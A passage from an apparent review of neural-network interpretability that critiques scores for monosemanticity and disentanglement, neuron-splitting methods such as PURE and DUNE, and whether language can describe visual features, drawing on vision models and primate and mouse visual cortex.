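Researchers sometimes avoid these scores and treat a unit as monosemantic if a model can write a description that predicts its activations. Zhang and Wang argue in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that this confuses being describable with being monosemantic. A description that lists five unrelated concepts can score as well as one that names a single concept if it predicts the activations equally well.

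A description can score perfectly on all the earlier tests of faithfulness even when the unit is highly polysemantic. If a unit responds to cats, cars, snow, violins and bridges, a description that names all five can have perfect precision, recall and correlation. Longer descriptions make this problem worse, because formulas or weighted sums of up to ten concepts, for example, can cover more meanings without lowering the score. If the average label score is higher for one model than for another, its units may therefore be simpler, or the labels may only be better at listing what complicated units do.

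One could try to count a unit's meanings by limiting its description to one concept and measuring how much the score improves when more are allowed. A large improvement would suggest several meanings, but it could also occur because the vocabulary lacks a word for the unit's single meaning. For example, the images for Mu and Andreas's "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" all showed vertical rails. A person would still have to look at the images to tell which explanation is right.

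Conversely, a unit can have one meaning but no adequate description. Suppose a unit responds to a particular curved outline that has no common name. A VLM might label it a handle in one patch, a horn in another and a banana in a third, which would give the unit a high CPE. Its images might still form a single group in an encoder that represents shape well, so the unit would count as monosemantic under VPS. A high CPE together with high visual similarity therefore suggests that the feature lacks a name rather than that the unit has several meanings.

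A unit that scores low on both kinds of measure may still be polysemantic outside its top images. CPE and VPS use 15 images per unit, and SemanticLens usually uses 30. Neuron 136 in ResNet-50 responds to snow at its strongest activations and to dogs at weaker ones. It might look monosemantic on all of these scores because they would leave out the dog pictures. The MonoSemanticity score includes them but gives them less weight. If the dog pictures activate the neuron half as strongly as the snow pictures, a dog-snow pair has half the weight of a snow-snow pair, and a dog-dog pair has a quarter. Enough dog pictures could still lower the score noticeably, but the score alone would not show whether the neuron had a second meaning or one broad meaning with varied examples.

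## Disentanglement and how it differs from having one meaning

Unlike monosemanticity, disentanglement is a property of a set of units, usually a layer. Bau and colleagues describe a disentangled representation as one whose variables line up with a meaningful breakdown of the problem. For photographs of pets, one unit might represent the species, another the coat colour and another the background.

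### Four conditions on a set of units

Zhang and Wang state what an ideal set of units looks like by mapping the units onto a fixed list of concepts:

- Each unit carries one concept, which is monosemanticity required of every unit.
- Each concept has one unit, so there are no duplicates.
- Every concept on the list has a unit.
- Every unit carries some concept, so none is unused.

A layer can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the other three. Suppose the list consists of cat, car and snow:

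| Units in the layer | Condition that fails | Practical result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cat, cat, car, snow | one unit per concept | Switching off one cat unit leaves the other |
| cat-or-car, snow | one concept per unit | Switching off the cat unit also removes cars |
| cat, car | every concept has a unit | A search for snow finds nothing |
| cat, car, snow, one that never activates | no unused units | One unit has nothing to label |

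If two units both represent cats, every unit still has one clear meaning and could have a perfect label, so scoring units one at a time can't reveal the duplication.

Whether a layer meets the conditions depends on how detailed the concept list is. A unit for tabbies and a unit for Siamese cats are duplicates if the list has only "cat", but not if it lists the two separately. Zhang and Wang therefore fix the level of detail before applying the conditions. The number of units also matters. With fewer units than concepts, some concepts must share a unit or go without one, and with more, some units must be duplicates or unused.

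Zhang and Wang also want few units to be active on any one input, because people can't easily read an explanation with a thousand terms. SAE-based models differ widely in how many features they activate. On three datasets, Alshami and colleagues counted about 615 active features per image for DN-CBM, 256 for MSAE and 85 to 95 for CFM. Only about 1,260 of DN-CBM's 6,144 features were active on at least one image in a given dataset. That number was almost the same for photographs of birds and everyday objects, so many of the other features may never activate.

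### Counting concepts and rotating the axes

Network Dissection sums up a layer by its number of unique detectors. It gives each unit its best-matching label, then counts the different concepts among the labels that pass the IoU cut-off. A layer with two cat units, a car unit and a snow unit would score 3, the same as it would with only one cat unit. A layer with a cat-or-car unit and a snow unit would score 2, because the mixed unit gets only one label. Mixed units and missing concepts therefore lower the count, but duplicates don't affect it.

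Bau and colleagues used this count to test whether it makes sense to label individual neurons. They cite a 2013 study by Szegedy and colleagues that found no difference in interpretability between single units and random combinations of units. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) describe two possibilities. Either a typical direction in the layer reveals an interpretable concept, so individual neurons are not special, or training produces special axes that align concepts with individual neurons.

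The test used the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. If f(x) is the list of channel activations at one position in an image, a random rotation Q turns it into Qf(x), so each rotated unit is a weighted sum of all 256 channels. Rotation reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%. If the original channels were no more likely to match concepts than the rotated units, rotation would have changed which concepts had detectors but not how many. When the researchers rotated the layer gradually, the count fell as the rotation grew.

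The network's accuracy did not change at all. This follows from the design, since one can add a step that undoes the rotation before the rest of the network, g, continues:

g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

The output for each image stays the same, so a network can classify equally well whether its units match many concepts or few, and high accuracy doesn't prove disentanglement.

The experiment is good evidence that neurons are privileged axes in this layer, in the sense that they match listed concepts far more often than random directions do. But they may not be the best axes, since other directions, such as those an SAE learns, may separate concepts better. The rotated layer is also an example of the mixing by rotation that Shi and colleagues offer as an alternative to superposition.

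The size of the drop depends partly on the word list, because a unit that detects something missing from Broden isn't counted. The researchers used the same list before and after the rotation, so a short list alone can't explain the drop. But some rotated units might respond to coherent patterns that have no label in Broden, as random directions in BERT seemed to. Showing people the top images for the rotated units would help check the 80% figure.

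The list has a stronger effect on comparisons between layers. Zhou and colleagues report that human descriptions named a colour for 36 of the 57 interpretable units in AlexNet's first layer. Broden has only 11 colours, so those 36 units can add at most 11 to the count. In the last convolutional layer, the descriptions named an object for 114 of the 194 interpretable units, and Broden has 584 objects.

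Ordinary training choices can also affect how well concepts line up with neurons. Bau and colleagues trained the same AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of unique detectors fell considerably. They suspect that the rescaling makes it easy for the network to rotate its axes during training.

In a modified AlexNet, widening the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels produced many more unique detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few. The extra units may have been duplicates, mixtures or detectors of things that Broden doesn't list. Bau and colleagues suggest that the network may have reached its capacity to separate concepts, or that separating more of them may not improve scene recognition.

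### Purity

Alshami and colleagues propose a score, purity, that does penalise duplicates. It applies to CBMs whose designers chose the concepts in advance, because it needs to know which images truly contain each one. For a concept C and a unit's output U, the first step is to compute the variation of information:

VI = H(C|U) + H(U|C)

H(C|U) is the uncertainty about the concept once the unit's output is known, and H(U|C) is the uncertainty about the unit's output once the concept is known. The agreement between a concept and a unit is A = 1 / (1 + VI), which equals 1 if each determines the other exactly. A concept's purity is its agreement with the best-matching unit minus its agreement with the second-best, and the model's score is the average purity over all concepts.

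The values below are calculated from the formula, not taken from the paper, using yes-or-no outputs and measuring uncertainty in bits. "Unrelated" units detect other, statistically independent concepts that are equally common.

| Case | Best agreement | Second-best | Purity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One perfect detector, concepts in 50% of images | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| One perfect detector, concepts in 5% of images | 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
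| Two identical perfect detectors | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only unrelated units, concepts in 50% of images | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

A purity of 0 can therefore mean that the model detects a concept perfectly with two units or that it doesn't detect the concept at all. The low score for duplicates makes sense for editing the model, since changing one unit would leave the other in place. But it is a misleading measure of whether the units' labels are right. Reporting the best agreement alongside purity would distinguish the two cases.

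The dataset can also lower the score. If two listed concepts always occur together, such as a black wing and a black tail, even a perfect CBM has two units that match each concept equally well, so both concepts score 0. Rare concepts have a lower maximum score, as the table shows, so purity is hard to compare across datasets.

Comparisons between models on the same dataset are safer. On all three datasets, Alshami and colleagues found that hard CBMs, which pass only yes-or-no concept predictions to the classifier, had higher purity than soft CBMs, which pass richer values such as probabilities. However, the hard models were sometimes less accurate. On PartImageNet, which has 40 part concepts for 158 classes, they classified only 9–10% of images correctly, compared with 71–75% for the soft models.

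Even a classifier given the true yes-or-no concepts reached only about 12%. The soft models must therefore pass on information beyond whether each part is present. A unit labelled "wheel" in such a model may detect wheels accurately and still carry other information about the class that the label omits.

### Dictionary disentanglement

SAE features have no official concepts to compare with, so Alshami and colleagues look for duplicates in the geometry of the decoder. Let dᵢ be the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, and K the number of features. The score for feature i is

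DI(i) = 1 − (1 / (K − 1)) Σ max(0, dᵢ·dⱼ)

where the sum covers every other feature j. Negative cosines count as 0 because opposite directions aren't duplicates. Dictionary disentanglement is the average of DI(i) over all features. DN-CBM, MSAE and CFM all scored high, with MSAE and CFM closest to 1.

Alshami and colleagues warn that the score measures geometric redundancy, not whether features are meaningful. The formula implies that it is a weak test even of redundancy. DN-CBM and MSAE each have 6,144 directions in a space of 768 dimensions. Cosines between random directions in that space are centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036. With negative values set to 0, they average 0.036/√(2π), or about 0.014, so a dictionary of random directions would score about 0.986.

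If every direction in such a dictionary had one exact duplicate, one of the 6,143 cosines in each feature's average would change from about 0 to 1, and the score would fall by less than 0.0002. Even if every direction occurred ten times, the score would fall by less than 0.002. By contrast, if every pair of directions had a cosine of 0.1, the score would be 0.9, although no two features would be close to identical. A low score may therefore reflect a component that all the directions share.

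Reporting each direction's highest cosine similarity with any other direction would be more informative. The maximum is 1 for an exact duplicate and would typically be below 0.2 for random directions in a dictionary of this size. Zhang and Wang look for this kind of redundancy, where distinct features have nearly identical decoder directions.

A measure based only on angles can't be used to determine whether the directions match concepts. AlexNet's 256 channels are at right angles to each other, so they would score 1. The rotated units would get the same score because they are also at right angles, even though they have 80% fewer unique detectors.

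### Splitting neurons by what feeds them

Some methods try to separate a mixed neuron's meanings by looking at its inputs. They assume that if a neuron responds to both cats and cars, different units in the layer below will drive it in each case. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, apply this idea to the second-to-last layer of ResNets trained on ImageNet:

1. Find the 100 images that activate the neuron most.
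2. For each image, estimate the contribution of every unit i in the layer below as Rᵢ = aᵢ × ∂a/∂aᵢ. Here a is the neuron's activation, aᵢ is the lower unit's activation, and the derivative says how strongly a responds to a small change in aᵢ.
3. Divide the 100 lists of contributions into two clusters. The researchers also tried three, four and five.
4. Treat each cluster as a "virtual" neuron, and assign any new image to the cluster whose centre is closest to that image's contributions.

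PURE separated one neuron's images into those of hairy dogs and those of mazes. It doesn't change the network, so its virtual neurons are a way of sorting images rather than new parts that someone could edit.

The researchers evaluated PURE by cropping the images to the regions that mattered to the neuron and embedding the crops with CLIP. In a good clustering, crops from the same cluster are close together in the embedding space and crops from different clusters are far apart. PURE did better on both measures than an earlier method that clusters the layer's activations. It did nearly as well as clustering the crops by their DINOv2 embeddings, which the researchers treated as an ideal visual separation.

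An example from Dreyer and colleagues casts doubt on this test. Neuron 271 in ResNet-50 seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both dog ears and toy windmills. CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills, so splitting the neuron into a dog part and a windmill part would improve the score even though the neuron probably has one meaning. The researchers ask whether disentanglement should follow visual differences or the differences that are relevant to the model.

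The assumption about inputs can also fail. A neuron might detect dogs by combining one lower unit for left-facing heads with another for right-facing heads. Clustering its inputs could then produce two dog units, which would break the condition of one unit per concept.

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, turn the clusters into real subunits by dividing the neuron's incoming weights. Their clustering method chooses the number of clusters itself, so a neuron with only one cluster stays whole. If an input matters clearly more to one cluster, or to a few, the corresponding subunits receive its weight. Otherwise, all the subunits share the weight equally. A simplified cat-or-car neuron might divide like this:

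| Input from the layer below | Original weight | Cat subunit | Car subunit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fur | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| wheels | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| bright light | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For a brightly lit cat, with fur and light both at 1 and wheels at 0, the subunits give 0.7 and 0.1. These add up to 0.8, exactly the original neuron's value before its activation function. The sum matches for every image, so DUNE leaves the network's accuracy unchanged, whereas SAEs usually reduce it somewhat because they rebuild activations imperfectly.

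### What the success scores depend on

Exact reconstruction is a real advantage, but it is no evidence that DUNE has separated the meanings. Any division of the weights that adds up to the original has it, including a random one. Bağcı and colleagues therefore use several other scores, which rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Score | What it compares | Depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PURE's cluster distances | CLIP embeddings of cropped images | images |
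| C-Score | the network's own embeddings of a unit's top 100 images | images |
| LLM Rank | grids of top images, judged by three VLMs | images and words |
| SIM@1 | a unit's activations and those predicted from a one-concept label | words and images |
| R² | rebuilt and original activations | geometry alone |
| Stability | directions from repeated runs | geometry alone |

Language also indirectly influences PURE's score, because CLIP learned from captions. C-Score doesn't use an outside encoder, but it depends on how the network under study arranges images. SIM@1 is the correlation test that Oikarinen and Weng used for weighted sums, limited to one concept per unit. The VLM judges are prompted to describe what the images in each grid have in common before choosing the more coherent grid, so a pattern without a name may be at a disadvantage.

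The table below gives results for the last layer of a DINOv2 model, multiplied by 100. Apart from the original neurons, each method had about eight times as many units as the layer has neurons:

| Method | C-Score | SIM@1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| Neurons split at random | 35.7 | 13.4 |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 |
| Directions from clustered activations | 78.6 | 27.3 |
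| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 |

The random split shows that DUNE's improvement doesn't come merely from having more units. The directions from clustered activations have the highest C-Score in the table, but Bağcı and colleagues point out that these directions are cluster centres in the same space that C-Score uses to compare images. The labels for these directions predicted activations less well than DUNE's did, which shows that a geometric score can mislead.

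DUNE's advantage varies between networks. In ConvNeXtV2, its SIM@1 was 18.5, only slightly better than the original neurons' 18.2, while one SAE reached 33.0. On DINOv2, Semi-NMF won 78% of its VLM-judged comparisons and DUNE won 67%. However, Semi-NMF reduced the network's classification accuracy from 84.3% to 78.3%.

None of these scores penalises duplicates within a layer. DUNE splits each neuron separately, so if three neurons respond partly to dogs, it may produce three dog subunits. Each could have one meaning and score well. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy and note that pruning the duplicates would prevent exact reconstruction. DUNE may therefore make units more likely to have a single meaning, but also more likely to share that meaning with other units.

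Their editing experiment suggests that concepts are indeed spread over several subunits. They tried to remove one object, such as a cake, from the captions that a VLM writes. To find the relevant subunits, they asked the VLM whether the object was in the picture and estimated how much each subunit supported the answer "yes". They then set the strongest supporters to zero:

| Units set to zero | Captions that no longer mention the object | Other objects still mentioned |
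| --- | --- | --- |
| DUNE subunits with 20% of the support | 10.8% | 83.6% |
| All supporting DUNE subunits | 69.1% | 56.3% |
| All supporting original neurons | 18.9% | 77.7% |

The subunits gave more control than the original neurons. But if one subunit had provided most of the support for "cake", it would have been in the 20% group, and removing that group should have had a much larger effect. Duplicates could explain the smaller effect, but the VLM may also infer a cake from the candles and plates that remain.

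## Whether words can capture visual concepts

Most of the labelling errors described so far have practical causes, such as a missing word, too few kinds of image or a model that misjudges a picture. A more basic criticism is that words are a poor medium for visual features, however good the method. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- A visual feature can be finer than any available phrase.
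- One phrase can cover things that look different.
- One appearance can draw many different phrases.
- A summary in words can therefore misstate a feature even when every word is true of the feature's images.

Alshami and colleagues used a short version of this argument to defend their image-based score, VPS, against the word-based CPE.

A label can be true of the images that activate a neuron most strongly and still mislead readers about how it responds to other images. *Curve Detectors* (2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, 3b:379, that responds to curves at one orientation. Many of its strongest images show clocks, so "clock" is true of them, but a simple drawing of an arc also activates the neuron. "Curve" is true of those images too and is a much better label. However, the images that lower the neuron's value most also contain curves, at orientations more than 45° from the preferred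 one. Someone who reads "curve" will wrongly expect those images to activate the neuron.

The argument's first premise is plainly true of many units if an "available phrase" means a single word. It is false if the phrase can be a text of any length, because printing the weights of every layer up to the unit would specify it exactly, though nobody would learn much from reading them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, likewise point out that researchers already have a network's full computation and don't regard that as understanding it. The practical issue is whether a description short enough to read and check can be accurate enough for its purpose.

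### Learning from examples and learning from words

If some visual features are too fine for language to describe, people should be able to learn them from examples but not from descriptions. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) tested this in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, using groups of images that two networks, SeLa and MoCo, had formed without human labels. SeLa sorts images into 3,000 groups itself, and the researchers divided MoCo's embeddings into the same number.

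To measure learnability, they showed participants ten images from a group and two new images, only one of which belonged to it. The participants had to pick the right one, so guessing would give 50%. To measure describability, the researchers replaced the ten examples with a short description written by a person. They sampled ten groups at each of seven levels of agreement with ImageNet's categories. The averages over all levels in this table are calculated from the published figures:

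| Groups of images | Correct with examples | Correct with a description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SeLa, lowest agreement with ImageNet | 71.8% | 84.2% |
| SeLa, all levels | 94.2% | 94.9% |
| MoCo, lowest agreement with ImageNet | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| MoCo, all levels | 96.8% | 94.3% |
| ImageNet's own categories | 99.0% | 95.6% |

As predicted, examples worked better than descriptions in both MoCo rows and for ImageNet's own categories. The margin was wide only at MoCo's lowest level, and even there descriptions worked far better than guessing. At SeLa's lowest level, descriptions worked better than examples. Laina and colleagues explain that a phrase such as "low quality photo" can convey what a group has in common more clearly than a few varied pictures.

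But these scores are a lenient test of whether descriptions capture fine distinctions, because the wrong image was chosen at random. The word "leopard" is enough to tell a snow leopard from a random photograph, even if the network's group contains only close-up portraits. In a harder version, the wrong image came from the most similar group, and participants who saw examples chose correctly only 55–75% of the time. Even with pictures, people often couldn't pick up the differences the networks had used to separate the images, so the limits of language can't be the whole explanation. Some of those differences may also be arbitrary. The researchers suspect that 3,000 groups, three times the number of ImageNet categories, split the images too finely.

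The same study supports the premise that one phrase can cover different appearances. SeLa formed several groups that would all receive the ImageNet label "snow leopard", although some contained portraits and others full-body views. It also separated indoor volleyball from beach volleyball, which ImageNet's labels don't distinguish. Automatic captions did reflect these differences, so ordinary phrases were specific enough where the label list was too coarse.

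Groups of images are also only a stand-in for units. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes a design that separates the two abilities for individual features. Participants see a synthetic image that excites the feature, and real images with heatmaps that show where it is active. In one task, they click where they expect the feature to be in a new image, and in another, they describe the feature. A feature that people located reliably but described badly would be good evidence for the first premise.

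### Features that had no name

High-low frequency detectors are a good test because nobody had a word for them in advance. These neurons respond where fine detail meets smooth blur; "frequency" means how quickly brightness changes across the image. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports fifteen of them in one early layer of InceptionV1.

The strongest images for one of these neurons include a microphone's lattice, a hummingbird's head feathers and the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick. A captioning model might name a different object in each, so a neuron that responds to one visual pattern would seem to have several meanings. If the model instead described what the images share, its label might be "object against a blurred background". That label fits many of the images, but the neuron also responds to the border between an MP3 player's brushed metal and its shiny screen, where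 there is no background. The researchers distinguish these neurons from boundary detectors because they can fire at a change in frequency without an object boundary.

To test their own description, the researchers drew patterns that varied in orientation and in the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded most to a limited range of orientations, and together the neurons covered the full circle. The researchers also traced the neurons' inputs and found two groups of units, one for high-frequency textures and one for low-frequency textures, arranged on opposite sides. Similar detectors exist in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet.

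This case counts against methods that choose from a list of known concepts, but it also weakens the claim that words can't describe unfamiliar features. Once the researchers had found the pattern by looking at images, they could explain it in one sentence of fairly ordinary English. Photographers have a related word, "bokeh", for the look of out-of-focus areas.

Curve detectors are a weaker example of an unnamed feature, because neuroscientists had already found them in animals and "curve" is an everyday word. They are more useful for showing how much work it can take to support a simple description. *Curve Detectors* separates several claims that the name might imply, each of which needs its own evidence: that curves themselves cause the activation, that many kinds of curve do so, that the neuron has no important second function, and that the whole family of neurons covers all orientations.

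For one of these tests, Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the article, sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations of neuron 3b:379. His categories were curves, imperfect curves, curves at a very different orientation, and unrelated images. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average activation. Some of the remainder came from his mistakes. When the researchers visualised which inputs had excited the neuron, many images he had marked as unrelated turned out to contain faint curves. Relying on his sorting alone would therefore have underrated the label's accuracy.

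Successful cases like these don't show how common describable features are, because researchers are more likely to write articles about features they can explain. A fair estimate would require a random sample of units and a record of the ones that couldn't be described.

### Shades, textures, positions and orientations

Numeric codes can identify individual shades of colour, the traditional example of something too fine-grained for words. The code #4B0082, for example, specifies one purple on a screen. If a unit responded to a narrow band of purples, its label could give the band's limits in these codes. That label would be far more precise than any of Broden's 11 colour names, but few readers could picture the colours without seeing a sample.

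Philosophers have debated a similar problem in human perception. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans doubted that people have as many colour concepts as shades they can tell apart. He argued that experience has content that doesn't depend on concepts. John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that someone looking at a sample can think of its colour as "that shade", a concept exactly as fine-grained as the experience. He added that the person must be able to recognise the shade for at least a short time after the sample is gone. Sean Kelly later objected that people can distinguish two shades side by side without being able to recognise either afterwards. The debate is about human experience rather than neural networks, but it suggests that a label like "that shade" is precise only for someone who can see the sample.

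Textures are harder to specify than shades because they have no equally simple numbering system. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, describe a type of neuron that illustrates the problem. They recorded neurons in the mouse primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area for vision, and trained a network to predict the responses. For each neuron, they generated 20 images that differed from each other as much as possible while keeping the predicted response to at least 85% of its maximum.

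Many neurons, which the researchers called bipartite cells, divided their part of the visual field in two. One half responded to almost any crop of a particular fine texture, while the other responded only to a fixed, coarser pattern. When the mice saw the generated images, 500 selected neurons responded on average about 75% as strongly as they did to their single best image.

The name "bipartite" describes the type of cell well, but not an individual cell. Two bipartite cells may need different textures and different fixed patterns, which are easier to show than to describe. Photographs alone might not have revealed the pattern either. Among more than 41 million crops of natural images, only 0.006% reached the 85% level, and only 37% of neurons had more than 20 such crops. A model that described each neuron from ordinary photographs would often have had too few of these crops to work from.

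Position is usually easy to express, but a labelling method can still miss it. A method that looks only for the object that images share will return "dog" even when "a dog in the upper left" would be more accurate. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) studies the embeddings that VLMs pass from the image model to the language model, and finds directions associated with an object's category, position or colour. If a direction's activation depends on position, the object's name alone can't fully predict it. The study doesn't show that the models use these directions to write their answers, and its interpretations rely mainly on the annotations of one image collection.

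Ten neurons in the same layer as 3b:379 detect curves, and each prefers different orientations. Labelling them all "curve" leaves out the main difference between them. Adding an angle would capture most of that difference, but no short phrase would capture the rest. With drawn curves, changes in angle or curvature that people could barely see moved the activations by several standard deviations. The researchers interpret this as fragility in the neurons, so a label that ignores it may still describe their role well. Such a label will be less useful for predicting how the network reacts to a deliberately altered image.

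### Describing neurons in a monkey's visual cortex

Neurons in the early visual cortex respond to many of these hard-to-name properties. Lad and colleagues used language models to describe 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4, a mid-level visual area, in macaque monkeys. Each neuron had a "digital twin", a model trained on recordings from the animals to predict the neuron's response to any image. The procedure was as follows:

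1. Run 1.2 million ImageNet images through the digital twin. Select the 15 that excite the neuron most and, if the neuron has enough background activity to suppress, the 15 that suppress it most.
2. Have Gemini 3.0 Pro write a caption for each image with enough detail for someone to redraw it.
3. Prompt the model to summarise each set of captions as a short description of what excites or suppresses the neuron.
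4. Turn each description into several prompts and have an image generator, Imagen 4.0, draw new pictures.
5. Rotate, resize and shift the pictures to find the version with the most extreme predicted response.

The model compares captions instead of pictures because VLMs are poor at spotting a low-level property, such as an orientation, across many images. As a control, the researchers applied step 5 to random photographs. The table gives the share of neurons for which the best picture reached the top or bottom 5% or 1% of responses to natural images:

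| Area and effect | 5%: from descriptions | 5%: random | 1%: from descriptions | 1%: random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V4, exciting | 96.1% | 8.8% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppressing | 97.6% | 13.3% | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, exciting | 96.1% | 8.1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, suppressing | 56.6% | 23.5% | 47.8% | 4.0% |

Random pictures given the same adjustments did much worse, so the descriptions clearly contained information about the neurons. For V4, the descriptions worked about as well for suppression as for excitation. This is strong evidence that language can name more than whole objects.

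The test is still easier to pass than the percentages suggest. The top 5% of ImageNet contains 60,000 images, whereas each description came from 15, so a picture could pass without exciting the neuron nearly as much as those 15 did. Like other tests on generated pictures, this one can't detect an overly narrow description. The responses were also predictions by the digital twins, as the researchers didn't show the new pictures to the monkeys. They kept only the neurons that the twins predicted well, 84% of those recorded in V1 and 52% in V4. The captioning model, the image generator and the V4 twin were also trained on similar kinds of photographs, so the results may not extend to other images.

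Step 5 matters most for the argument about words, because the search supplied details that the descriptions lacked. The descriptions generally identified what excited a neuron but often didn't specify its position, size or orientation. The 96.1% for V1 therefore measures the description and the search together. It doesn't show that words alone could specify orientation, which is central to what many V1 neurons do.

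Lad and colleagues also tested whether descriptions preserve the relationships between neurons. They calculated how similar every pair of neurons was according to the predicted activity, then did the same with embeddings of the neurons' top images, captions and descriptions. If two neurons are alike in one of these comparisons, they should be alike in the others. The correlations with the similarities based on neural activity were:

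| What represents each neuron | V4 | V1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image embeddings of its top images | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Text embeddings of the long captions | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Text embeddings of the short description | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Image embeddings of pictures drawn from the description | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Predicted neural responses to those pictures | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Image embeddings matched neural activity better than text embeddings in both V1 and V4. Much of the loss in V1 occurred when the model condensed long captions into a short description, but this step made no difference to the correlation in V4.

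The words explain at most part of the gap between images and text. The pictures generated from the descriptions contained no further information about the individual neuron, yet their image embeddings matched neural activity better than the descriptions' text embeddings did. The image generator used general knowledge of what the described things look like, as a human reader might. The text embeddings, which came from a small language model, apparently left out some of the visual information that the words conveyed.

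The poor results for suppression in V1 are harder to explain. Lad and colleagues list three possible limits on language that their experiments can't separate:

- The text used to train the models may rarely specify properties such as exact orientation.
- Current models may be unable to recognise or draw these properties reliably, even when a prompt specifies them.
- Language itself may be too coarse.

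They also suggest that many different kinds of image may suppress a V1 neuron, in which case one description would cover only some of them. This explanation fits the results better than a general limit on language, because descriptions of what excited the same neurons worked well. Language also seems the least likely cause of failure for simple V1 neurons. Neuroscientists often describe these neurons with a Gabor function, a striped patch that fades towards its edges, and a sentence can state its angle, stripe width and position in numbers. A program could draw the patch from those numbers. If such pictures suppressed the neurons and Imagen's did not, the failure would be due to the models.

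### Possible remedies and their costs

Longer descriptions can include an orientation, a position or a combination of conditions that a short label leaves out. A little extra detail can be enough, as in the captions that distinguished beach volleyball from indoor volleyball. But each added condition is another claim to check and makes matching images rarer. If a description has five independent conditions and each holds in 10% of images, all five hold in one image in 100,000. ImageNet's validation set, with 50,000 images, would more likely than not contain no example. Researchers would then have to generate suitable images, and image generators may get these details wrong.

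Length also makes descriptions harder to use. Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words could probably describe any concept at sufficient length. They compare relying on such descriptions to having to explain what a house is every time we mention one. Without the word "house", it would also be hard to form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

Showing example images beside the label puts McDowell's "that shade" into practice. It works well for colours and textures, and takes little extra work because most labelling methods have already collected the images. But readers must still work out which property the examples share. The clock images for neuron 3b:379 would mislead them, and people learned SeLa's least coherent groups more easily from a phrase than from pictures. Adding similar images that don't activate the unit would help, as would drawings that vary one property at a time. Even then,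 auditors can search thousands of units for a word more easily than for a picture, and they can't state a rule about a model's behaviour in pictures alone.

Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words. They argue that people and machines divide the world up differently, and that using a familiar word leads researchers to assume that a machine's concept is the same as theirs. On this view, one might say unit 150 in VGG-16 detects "airplane-M", with the M as a reminder that the machine's category may not match the human one. A new word should also be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. "High-low frequency detector" and "bipartite cell" seem to meet that standard.

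They cite a 2023 study by Schut and colleagues as evidence that people can learn unfamiliar machine concepts. Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. They argue that systems that surpass people are likely to widen the gap between human and machine concepts, and they reject the idea that larger models will make new words unnecessary by converging on human concepts.

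In their own experiments, they taught new words to a language model, Gemma. For each word, they added an entry to the model's vocabulary and trained only its embedding, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. One new word made the model much more likely to write answers of a requested length. Another made its guesses more varied when it had to find a number between 1 and 9. Without that word, it kept choosing 5 or 7 and had only about a 20% chance of finding the number in 100 guesses.

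A third word was meant to capture what the model rates as a good answer. The model rated answers written to be "extremely good" in this sense 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good". The word let the researchers refer to the model's preference, but they had to read the answers to understand it. For a recipe request, the word led to effusive language and its negation to a refusal.

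The experiments didn't involve vision, so it is unclear how well the method would work for visual features. New words also have to be taught. That is reasonable for a family of neurons that occurs in many networks, but nobody will learn a separate word for each of the 65,536 features in an SAE like the one Kulkarni and colleagues trained, and a word that people haven't learned is no more informative to them than the feature's number.

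Better VLMs would help if current ones miss something that words could express. Lad and colleagues noticed that descriptions of position and orientation improved from one generation of models to the next. Models that could reliably compare many images might also find a shared texture or angle without first turning each image into text. But if the same model, or one trained on similar data, also judges the descriptions, its judgements may contain the same mistakes. More precise descriptions can also be harder for people to check. A rater can see at a glance whether a picture contains stripes, but would need to measure them to confirm a 30° tilt.
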